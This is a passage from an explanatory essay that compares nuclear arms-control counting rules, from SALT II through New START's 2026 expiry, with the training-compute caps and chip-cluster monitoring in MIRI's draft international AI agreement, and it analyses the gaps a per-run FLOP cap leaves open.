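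- 1,320 for missile launchers with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles combined.
- 1,200 for missile launchers with MIRVs.
- 820 for land-based launchers with MIRVs.

Since nobody could see inside a silo, the treaty counted launchers by type. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some held a missile with one warhead. The treaty also counted every silo at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

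The number of warheads for each missile type came from flight tests, in which warheads separate high above the Earth, where the other side's radars can track them. SALT II listed the largest number each country had released from each existing missile. The number was seven for the American Minuteman III, 14 for the Poseidon, and ten for the Soviet RS-20, the largest missile in service. Neither country could test or deploy an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than its listed number. To stop either country from practising releases in secret, the treaty also counted each release manoeuvre by the bus, the part of the missile that carries the warheads, whether or not a warhead came off.

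A ceiling based on the number of warheads tested on a missile can be far above the number it actually carries. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three. A ceiling of seven would have let the United States more than double the missile's load, so it separately promised to stay at three.

Even with these rules, the limits left room for growth. The Soviet Union could have filled its 820 land-based places with its 308 heavy missiles, at ten warheads each, and 512 RS-18s (the Soviet name for the SS-19), at six each. Those missiles alone would have carried 6,152 warheads, compared with about 5,000 on its entire strategic force at the start of 1979.

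SALT II restricted new designs as well as numbers. Each country could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile, which had to be light and carry no more than ten warheads. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing types in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the bus. The treaty also barred both countries from fitting existing MIRVed missiles with lighter warheads than they had already tested. Lighter warheads would have made it easier to fit more onto each missile.

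The 5% rule led to a dispute. In the 1980s the Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new type and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the older SS-13. The Reagan administration calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was too large for a modernised SS-13 and called the missile a violation. The definition of a new type did not mention guidance, so either side could make a missile far more accurate without using up its one new type.

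The US Senate never ratified SALT II, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments broadly kept to its limits anyway until November 1986, when the United States exceeded one of them by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles.

### Accountable warheads under START I

START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, was the first of these agreements to cap warheads. Its text, the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers and 6,000 accountable warheads, of which at most 4,900 could be on missiles. Each side had seven years to reach these limits, with interim warhead limits of 9,150 after three years and 7,950 after five. The treaty also capped the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes, a little over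 half the Soviet level in 1990.

The two governments agreed on a number of warheads for each existing missile type and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. For a new type, the starting point was again the largest number of warheads in any flight test. A country might have tried to cheat this rule by testing a large missile with one small warhead and adding more later. START I therefore set a minimum based on what the missile could lift:

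minimum count ≈ 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested

The treaty rounded the result down. For example, a new single-warhead missile with a 1,100 kg throw-weight and a 100 kg warhead would count as at least four warheads.

Either side could lower the count for an existing missile by removing some of its warheads, which planners call downloading. START I limited downloading to 1,250 warheads in total because a country could later put them back. If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, or any from a Minuteman III, it also had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one.

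The rules for bombers were much more generous. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. Any bomber beyond those numbers counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. A bomber with only bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. A B-52 could carry 20 cruise missiles, so a hundred of them could carry 2,000 warheads but count as 1,000.

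### The Moscow Treaty and New START

In 2002, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which was about a page long. It limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired. It did not define these warheads, set rules for counting them or provide for its own inspections. American officials used their own definition, which included warheads on missiles and weapons at bomber bases but excluded most spares and everything in central storage. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, before the deadline.

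New START capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, warheads at 1,550, and launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, at 800. It dropped the fixed warhead count for each missile type. The warhead total instead included the actual warheads on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed bomber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Inspectors visiting a base received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried and chose one missile to check. The crew could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors could still count the covered objects.

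The one-warhead rule for bombers could make a large change on paper with no change in the force. Suppose the United States had 1,490 warheads on missiles, 710 weapons at bomber bases and 60 nuclear bombers:

- By the American method under the Moscow Treaty: 1,490 + 710 = 2,200
- By the New START method: 1,490 + 60 = 1,550

The first total is the top of the Moscow Treaty's range and the second is the New START limit. In this example, the United States could have met the new limit without removing any weapons. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* described the new limit as 30% lower than the old one, which is correct for the ceilings, but the two treaties counted different things. The New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critique on a blog run by Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, made this objection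 at the time. It added that a country at the bottom of the Moscow range would need to remove only 150 weapons, or less than 9%.

The rule could also overstate the number of loaded weapons. American bombers have not routinely carried nuclear weapons since 1992, so on an ordinary day 60 bombers counted as 60 warheads while carrying none. Negotiators accepted a crude number partly because bomber weapons sit in storage and are hard to tie to a particular aircraft. Bombers are also slower than missiles, which makes them less suited to a surprise attack.

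### Did START limit nuclear stockpiles?

MIRI describes START I as an agreement on "the sizes of their nuclear stockpiles" that made each country phase out more than four thousand warheads. That number is correct only for accountable warheads. In the treaty's opening data exchange, the United States declared 10,563 accountable warheads and the Soviet Union declared 10,271. To reach the treaty's limit of 6,000, the United States had to remove 4,563 from the count and the Soviet Union had to remove 4,271.

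A country could remove a warhead from the count without dismantling it. START I set rules for destroying silos, submarine tubes and bombers, but it let countries store the warheads in bunkers. The United States kept many as a reserve, or "hedge", in case relations with Russia worsened or a fault appeared in another type of warhead.

START I had little effect on the total US stockpile, according to figures the government later declassified. The stockpile fell by about 4%, from about 11,000 warheads in 1994, when the treaty entered into force, to about 10,500 in 2001, when both sides finished the reductions. "Stockpiles" is therefore the wrong word in MIRI's text. New START did not limit the whole stockpile either. Its limit of 800 launchers and bombers included spare ones, but the treaty set no limit on spare warheads, and RFE/RL notes that it did not cover non-strategic weapons.

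### What caused the cuts after 1991?

The American stockpile fell from about 22,200 warheads in 1989 to about 3,750 in 2023. By outside estimates, the Soviet stockpile was around 40,000 in 1986, and the Russian stockpile is a little over 4,000 now. How much arms control contributed to these reductions is disputed.

One reason to doubt that the treaties caused the American reductions is that about 60% of the reduction had already happened by 1994, before START I was in force. Much of it came from George H. W. Bush's decision, announced in September 1991, to withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases. Gorbachev answered with similar withdrawals a week later, and neither step needed a treaty. In November 2001, George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200, six months before he signed a treaty with the same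 numbers. His administration then halved the whole stockpile between 2003 and 2007, although no agreement required this.

In his 1992 book *House of Cards*, Colin Gray, a strategist who had advised the Reagan administration, argued that rival states cannot agree on serious limits while they need them, and can agree only once their rivalry has faded and the limits matter less. Lamberth and Scharre reach the milder conclusion that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. SALT fits this pattern fairly well, because during the most competitive years the two governments limited launchers they had mostly finished building and left out the MIRVs they were about to deploy.

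Defenders of the treaties can point out that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the main START ceilings, 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, at Reykjavik in October 1986, three years before the Berlin Wall fell. The treaty also gave the successor states a ready framework when the Soviet Union broke up. They joined START I through the Lisbon Protocol, which arranged for strategic warheads outside Russia to be moved there or destroyed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their weapons, which would surely have been harder without an agreed procedure. Later, both militaries designed their new forces around New START's numbers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

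The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the fall in total stockpiles, since so much of that fall was in weapons that no treaty covered. The treaties had more effect on deployed strategic forces. They set deadlines, required each side to destroy launchers, and let each side see that the other was doing the same. No one can know whether the two governments would have cut these forces as far without that assurance.

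### Better weapons in the same numbers

Each treaty counted a warhead or launcher as one unit, however accurate it was. Against a hardened target such as a silo, accuracy matters more than yield. By outside estimates, the Polaris A-3 submarine missile of the 1960s typically missed by about 900 metres, while the Trident II, which entered service in 1990, misses by about 100 metres. By the formula for destroying silos, one Trident warhead is worth about 80 Polaris warheads of equal yield. The comparison is crude, since designers never meant Polaris for hardened targets.

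While rebuilding the W76 submarine warhead, the United States also improved its fuze, the device that triggers the explosion. The old fuze triggered at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path would pass over the target silo and explode too far beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's height well before impact, calculates how far off course it is, and adjusts the height of the explosion. A warhead that would have overshot can then explode above the silo, close enough to destroy it.

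Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated in 2017 that the new fuze roughly tripled the ability of American missiles to destroy hardened targets. The number of deployed warheads was falling towards the New START limit at the time. Their figure depends on assumptions about accuracy and silo strength that outsiders cannot check, but a country can reduce its warheads under a treaty while the remaining ones become more dangerous to the other side's forces.

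### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier over American support for Ukraine, and had stopped exchanging data and sending notifications. Inspectors had not visited since the pandemic began in 2020. Without inspectors to count warheads, the State Department relied on intelligence. It found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, but thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

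In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that the offer sounded like a good idea, but Washington did not respond before the deadline, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Trump then rejected the offer, and his administration called for a new agreement that would include China. A week after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did. An American official indicated that the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

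No treaty capped strategic weapons between 1977, when SALT I expired, and December 1994, when START I entered into force. SALT II never entered into force. The Federation of American Scientists was therefore not quite right to call the present situation the first time since 1972 without such a cap. For most of that earlier 17-year gap, the two governments kept to limits that did not legally bind them. The present situation is a little like that period, but neither government has promised as much.

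Both countries could quickly expand their deployed arsenals by returning stored warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could increase the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to at most 800. It could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines, where each missile now carries four or five but could take eight. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* gives a maximum of 14 for some types of warhead. Bombers would be the fastest option, since crews could load hundreds of a total of up to 800 weapons within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers.

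If both sides used all this capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation considers this highly unlikely. Each submarine would have to return to port to load the extra warheads, and fully loaded missiles would give commanders less flexibility. A gradual increase seems more plausible. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that the United States had confirmed it was ready to use its stored warheads and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons. He said it was not yet talking about a direct increase.

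No agreement has replaced New START. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (Dave DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It also gave no timetable, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

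China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks, a possible sign of movement. But Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would reduce American forces by 2,000 weapons. He called deep cuts "a hard thing" for him to make.

In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposed that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze their missiles and bombers and promise not to add warheads to them. That promise would be hard to verify while American, Russian and Chinese inspectors cannot visit one another's bases. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that governments help each other monitor from space instead. Satellites could again count silos, mobile launchers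 and bombers, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried, just as they could not in 1972.

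## How would a per-run cap and a limit on chip holdings work?

MIRI's draft agreement would cap the size of each training run but not the number of chips a country may own, so it has no equivalent of START's warhead ceilings. Governments would have to declare every sizeable cluster and let inspectors monitor its use. A country could keep adding chips as long as inspectors could track them, unless the agreement's governing council, at first only the United States and China, chose to limit production.

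The current version, by Scher and colleagues, rests on four numbers:

| Number | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | Nobody may carry out a larger run |
| 10²³ FLOP in a post-training run | Nobody may carry out larger post-training |
| 10²² FLOP in a training run | Anyone planning a larger run needs approval first |
| 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster | Owners must keep larger clusters in declared, monitored facilities |

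Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned would submit the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and give access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. During the run they could ask for copies of the partly trained model, and the agreement's technical body could order a pause. The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, allowed a run to go ahead if the supervising agency had not replied within 30 days. Both versions allow exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

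### The reasons for the three training limits

MIRI's drafters would rather limit what an AI system can do than how much computation is used to train it. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late, whereas they can estimate the FLOP beforehand. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that outsiders can check the figure by monitoring chips.

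The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is below what developers used for some strong open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much computation superintelligence would need, so MIRI did not derive the limit from one. Scaling laws relate training computation to a model's prediction error, but they assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and prediction error does not show which dangerous tasks a model can perform.

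MIRI therefore calls the limit a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins. It compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is. This uncertainty is a good reason for a low limit, but it would justify 3 × 10²³ or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP about equally well. The drafters also judged the danger using mid-2025 algorithms, and training has become more efficient since then.

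The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments could not recall the many whose parameters had been published, but they could still stop people from improving them much. DeepSeek-R1's post-training for reasoning used roughly eight times what the draft would allow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that this training took about 20% of the model's total computation, which is roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

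The drafters set the approval threshold at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. Inspectors watching runs above it would also see whether developers were getting more from the same computation. Setting the threshold there is a second gamble, that secret research will not make 10²² FLOP enough to build a superintelligence.

### The rule on clusters

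The monitoring rule applies to any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on one job. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would take the cluster over it.

Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared facilities, and would then update its register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, it would have to give two weeks' notice and get the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction.

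Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Owners could still run existing AI services, so inspectors would need to distinguish that work from training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods requires far more communication between chips than running a finished model does.

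The drafters chose 16 partly because few individuals owned that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because a cluster of that size would take about two years to complete a prohibited run. A higher limit would be easier to enforce. The drafters think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI admits that a 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but the drafters say it might have to fall to eight.

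A developer could try to get around the rule by linking many small clusters over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if the slow connections did not delay the training. The draft forbids this, and the later version added the memory limit to make it harder. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites research from Google DeepMind in which chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and the resulting model performed about as well. If that holds for large models, the speed of the links will be weak evidence of whether distant chips are training a model together.

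### How many runs fit under the cap

The computation available from a cluster depends on four things:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a real job achieves, typically 20–60% for large models, according to Erben and colleagues. The drafters assume 50%. They also assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Half of that is 9.9 × 10¹⁴, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

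- 10²² FLOP takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years.

Developers could not fit more operations under the cap by using less precise numbers, because the draft counts every operation as at least one FLOP, whatever its precision.

At the same efficiency, a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, or about 3,100 such runs in a year. In general:

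largest run ≤ cap

total FLOP in a year = capacity × one year

full-size runs in a year = total FLOP in a year ÷ cap

If negotiators lowered the cap to 10²³ FLOP, the same cluster could do 31,000 full-size runs, and its total compute would not change. To reduce that total, they would have to limit the number of chips or how much their owners use them. One H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a run at the 10²⁴ cap takes 32 chips a full year. To hold a company to a hundred of these runs a year, a government would have to limit it to about 3,200 H100s.

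The draft sets no quota on approvals, but the time needed for inspections would limit the number of large runs in practice. The owner of the 100,000-chip cluster would need eight or nine approvals a day to do 3,100 large runs a year, and inspectors would have to examine the code for each one. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, however. The same cluster could do about 310,000 of those in a year, or one every 100 seconds, using as much computation in total as the 3,100 large runs. The draft relies on its separate research restrictions to control what developers learn from these small runs.

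### Proposals that would limit the total

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap also set its main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Countries would have banned developing, possessing or using AI systems above the main limit, whereas MIRI would let people keep using existing models. The earlier treaty also set no limit on chips, and only required governments to report large concentrations of them and allow for their verification.

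The closest thing to an aggregate limit in MIRI's draft is an optional clause that would let the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, to stop a country from building up capacity and then leaving the agreement. The clause gives no figure and is missing from the earlier version. The drafters want any cap to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. They also mention banning new AI chips altogether, but only as a fallback in case governments cannot monitor production and stop smuggling.

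A production cap limits total holdings only slowly. If factories make the same number of chips every year and each chip lasts for the same time, the stock eventually settles at

stock = yearly production × lifetime

If two million chips were added each year and each lasted five years, for example, the stock would level off at ten million. The cap would also have to count H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because otherwise total capacity would keep rising as chips got faster.

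Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. They also propose production quotas, modelled partly on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, and a limit on how many chips each buyer could purchase. Of these, the purchase limit is the most like START's ceilings, though it would not affect chips that a company already owned. The paper does not suggest a number for either the production quotas or the purchase limit.

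Their proposal for offline licensing would limit the use of chips instead of their ownership. Each chip would have a FLOP budget, and once it had used this up, it would shut down or slow sharply until a regulator issued a new licence. At the speeds assumed above, a budget of 10²¹ FLOP would last an H100 about 12 days. A regulator that rationed licences could limit a company's total computation even if the company kept buying chips. Manufacturers could probably add this to existing chips within a year through a software update, but Al Ramiah and colleagues rate that version as easy to tamper with. Someone could also forge licences.

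They are less hopeful about limiting how many chips can work together, because a developer could split one large run into many small jobs, each within the limit. The arithmetic shows the same gap in a per-run cap. They recommend limiting the number of connected chips only alongside other mechanisms that track or restrict total computation over time.

### Thresholds in existing law

Several laws already use training computation as a threshold, but none bans a training run because of its size. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recommends using a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The Biden administration was the first government to adopt a compute threshold, in a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked.

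The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model risky enough. The European Commission (2025) uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI would ban, therefore normally brings only the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as complying with copyright law.

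Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer could therefore lose the right to sell a model in Europe for breaking the rules on risk, but a developer that follows them can train as large a model as it likes. Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

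California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. The largest developers of such models must publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how much compute a training run may use.

A legal threshold and a cap may need to move in opposite directions. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because they thought the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a cap meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Existing laws show that governments are willing to legislate FLOP thresholds, but those thresholds are a poor guide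 to where a cap should be.

### What counts as one run?

MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters. This covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data). It also covers large searches in which a developer tries many training settings, if the search updates parameters. The definition does not specify when two processes count as one run. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions used limits on time and distance to settle a similar question. Neither would work well here, because a developer can stop training, copy the model to another country and resume a month later.

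The lower limit on post-training closes part of this gap, because a developer who pretrained a model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP could add only 10²³ FLOP in the next run. But the developer could post-train the model repeatedly. For example, pretraining with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then post-training five times with 9 × 10²² FLOP each time would bring the total to 1.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any run breaking a limit. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse the later ones, but neither the definitions nor the article on training requires them to add the runs together.

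European law avoids this problem by counting computation per model instead of per run. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount used for training, which includes fine-tuning before release. Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, plus any that produces training signals specific to that model, such as its own attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning. If a developer trains several versions of a model and averages their parameters, the shared starting model counts once and each version's extra training is added. California's law also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and other major changes, along with that of the original run.

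Even a cumulative count needs a rule about what to leave out. Erben and colleagues would exclude failed experiments, abandoned versions and most data preparation. They would also exclude the computation another model uses to write reusable training data, partly to avoid penalizing companies that make their own data instead of buying it. The Act's explanatory text, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* quotes, includes generating such synthetic data in the count. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic data could therefore report quite different totals, depending on which reading regulators adopt.

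Regulators also have to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company takes on duties of its own if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Fixed figures apply if the company cannot find out or estimate the original amount. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP is far lower, and crossing it would be illegal whoever did the work.

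Regulators can check a developer's compute figure by calculating it in two ways, from the chips and hours used and from the size of the model and its training data. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both, since a large gap between them may mean that the developer has misreported something. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a hardware design in which a secure processor beside each chip would record the computation behind every intermediate result and pass the record on with that result. An inspector could then trace a finished model back to its random starting values and add up all the computation in between, even if the developer had split the training into many runs. This hardware is not available yet and would need several years of research.

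Counting compute per model would stop developers from building a large model out of many small runs, but it would leave out experiments that did not contribute to the model. MIRI's per-run count includes failed experiments, but it applies the cap to each one separately. Under either method, a laboratory could run experiments totaling a hundred times the cap and still comply, as long as no single run or finished model exceeded it.

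## How much AI research could continue beneath a per-run cap?

AI companies use only a small part of their research computing for the training runs that produce their released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Roughly $500 million of that, or a tenth, went to the final training runs for released models. Under a per-run cap, OpenAI could have continued most of the other nine tenths, except for any single experiment that exceeded the cap.

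The estimate is rough. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the rest of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied a guess at the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 an hour per chip). For the other models, it estimated the FLOP first and then worked out the cost.

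Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of the FLOP is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final run. The rest of the spending went to a mixture of small tests, synthetic data and whole models that the companies never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went to runs large enough for a cap to forbid.

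A developer's largest training run can shrink while its research budget grows. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI's projected research spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

### What developers can do with small runs

To test an idea, researchers usually train two small models that differ only in that idea and compare them. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast that companies need such experiments before they commit to a long, expensive run (Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes him). Researchers then use scaling laws to predict what the large run would achieve. They train a series of models of increasing size and fit a curve to the results:

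loss = E + k ÷ Cᵃ

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and k and a are fitted constants. Suppose the removable part of the error shrinks by 12% with each tenfold increase in computation across runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. If the pattern continues, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink it by another 40%. The developer could make this prediction without any run large enough to need approval under MIRI's draft. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so those runs used no more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

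Under a cap, nobody could check such a forecast by doing the full run. Loss also does not track capability consistently. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the evaluation group METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability have not sped up to match.

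AI systems have become good at choosing small experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining. The human or AI researcher described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it on one H100 and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with that time as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

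The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, unlike much frontier research. But the experiments were tiny. At the chip's rated speed, 40 hours of H100 time comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so an entire attempt used about a seventieth of what MIRI's draft would allow in one run without approval.

Developers can also improve a small model by giving it better data, such as answers written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models trained on about 800,000 examples from its larger ones. Even if every example ran to 10,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take only about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation.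 Distillation mostly spreads abilities that some model already has, but if a cap let people keep their existing models, many of those models would be stronger than anything a developer could legally train from scratch.

A per-run cap does not touch the computation that a finished model uses to answer a question. A model can reason for longer or try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

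1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The user still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan. A model needs about two operations for each parameter it uses to write a token, so DeepSeek-V3 could write roughly 13.5 trillion tokens with the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's draft allows for one training run. A developer could later train a model on the best of them. A job that only writes text would arguably not count as a training run, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

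Reinforcement learning counts as training, but it can add a lot of ability for the computation it takes. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5, which had a better pretraining loss, scored 137. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI made the preview version of o3 by training GPT-4o further, using between 1% and 30% as much computation as GPT-4o had taken. By the same estimates, GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so all of this happened well above MIRI's cap. It is an open question how much ability reinforcement learning could add within the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

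### How fast the requirement falls

The faster algorithmic efficiency grows, the sooner developers could reach a given level of ability under a fixed cap. Researchers estimate this growth by measuring how much less computation a later method needs to match an earlier result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match AlexNet, the image-recognition system that had set off the boom in neural networks. Over the same period, hardware improvements gave about 11 times as much computation for the same money.

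In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computation language models need. They fitted a scaling law to results on text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, counting each year's better methods as extra computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold fall each year, the same rate MIRI's drafters use.

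A later paper by some of the same researchers arrived at about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

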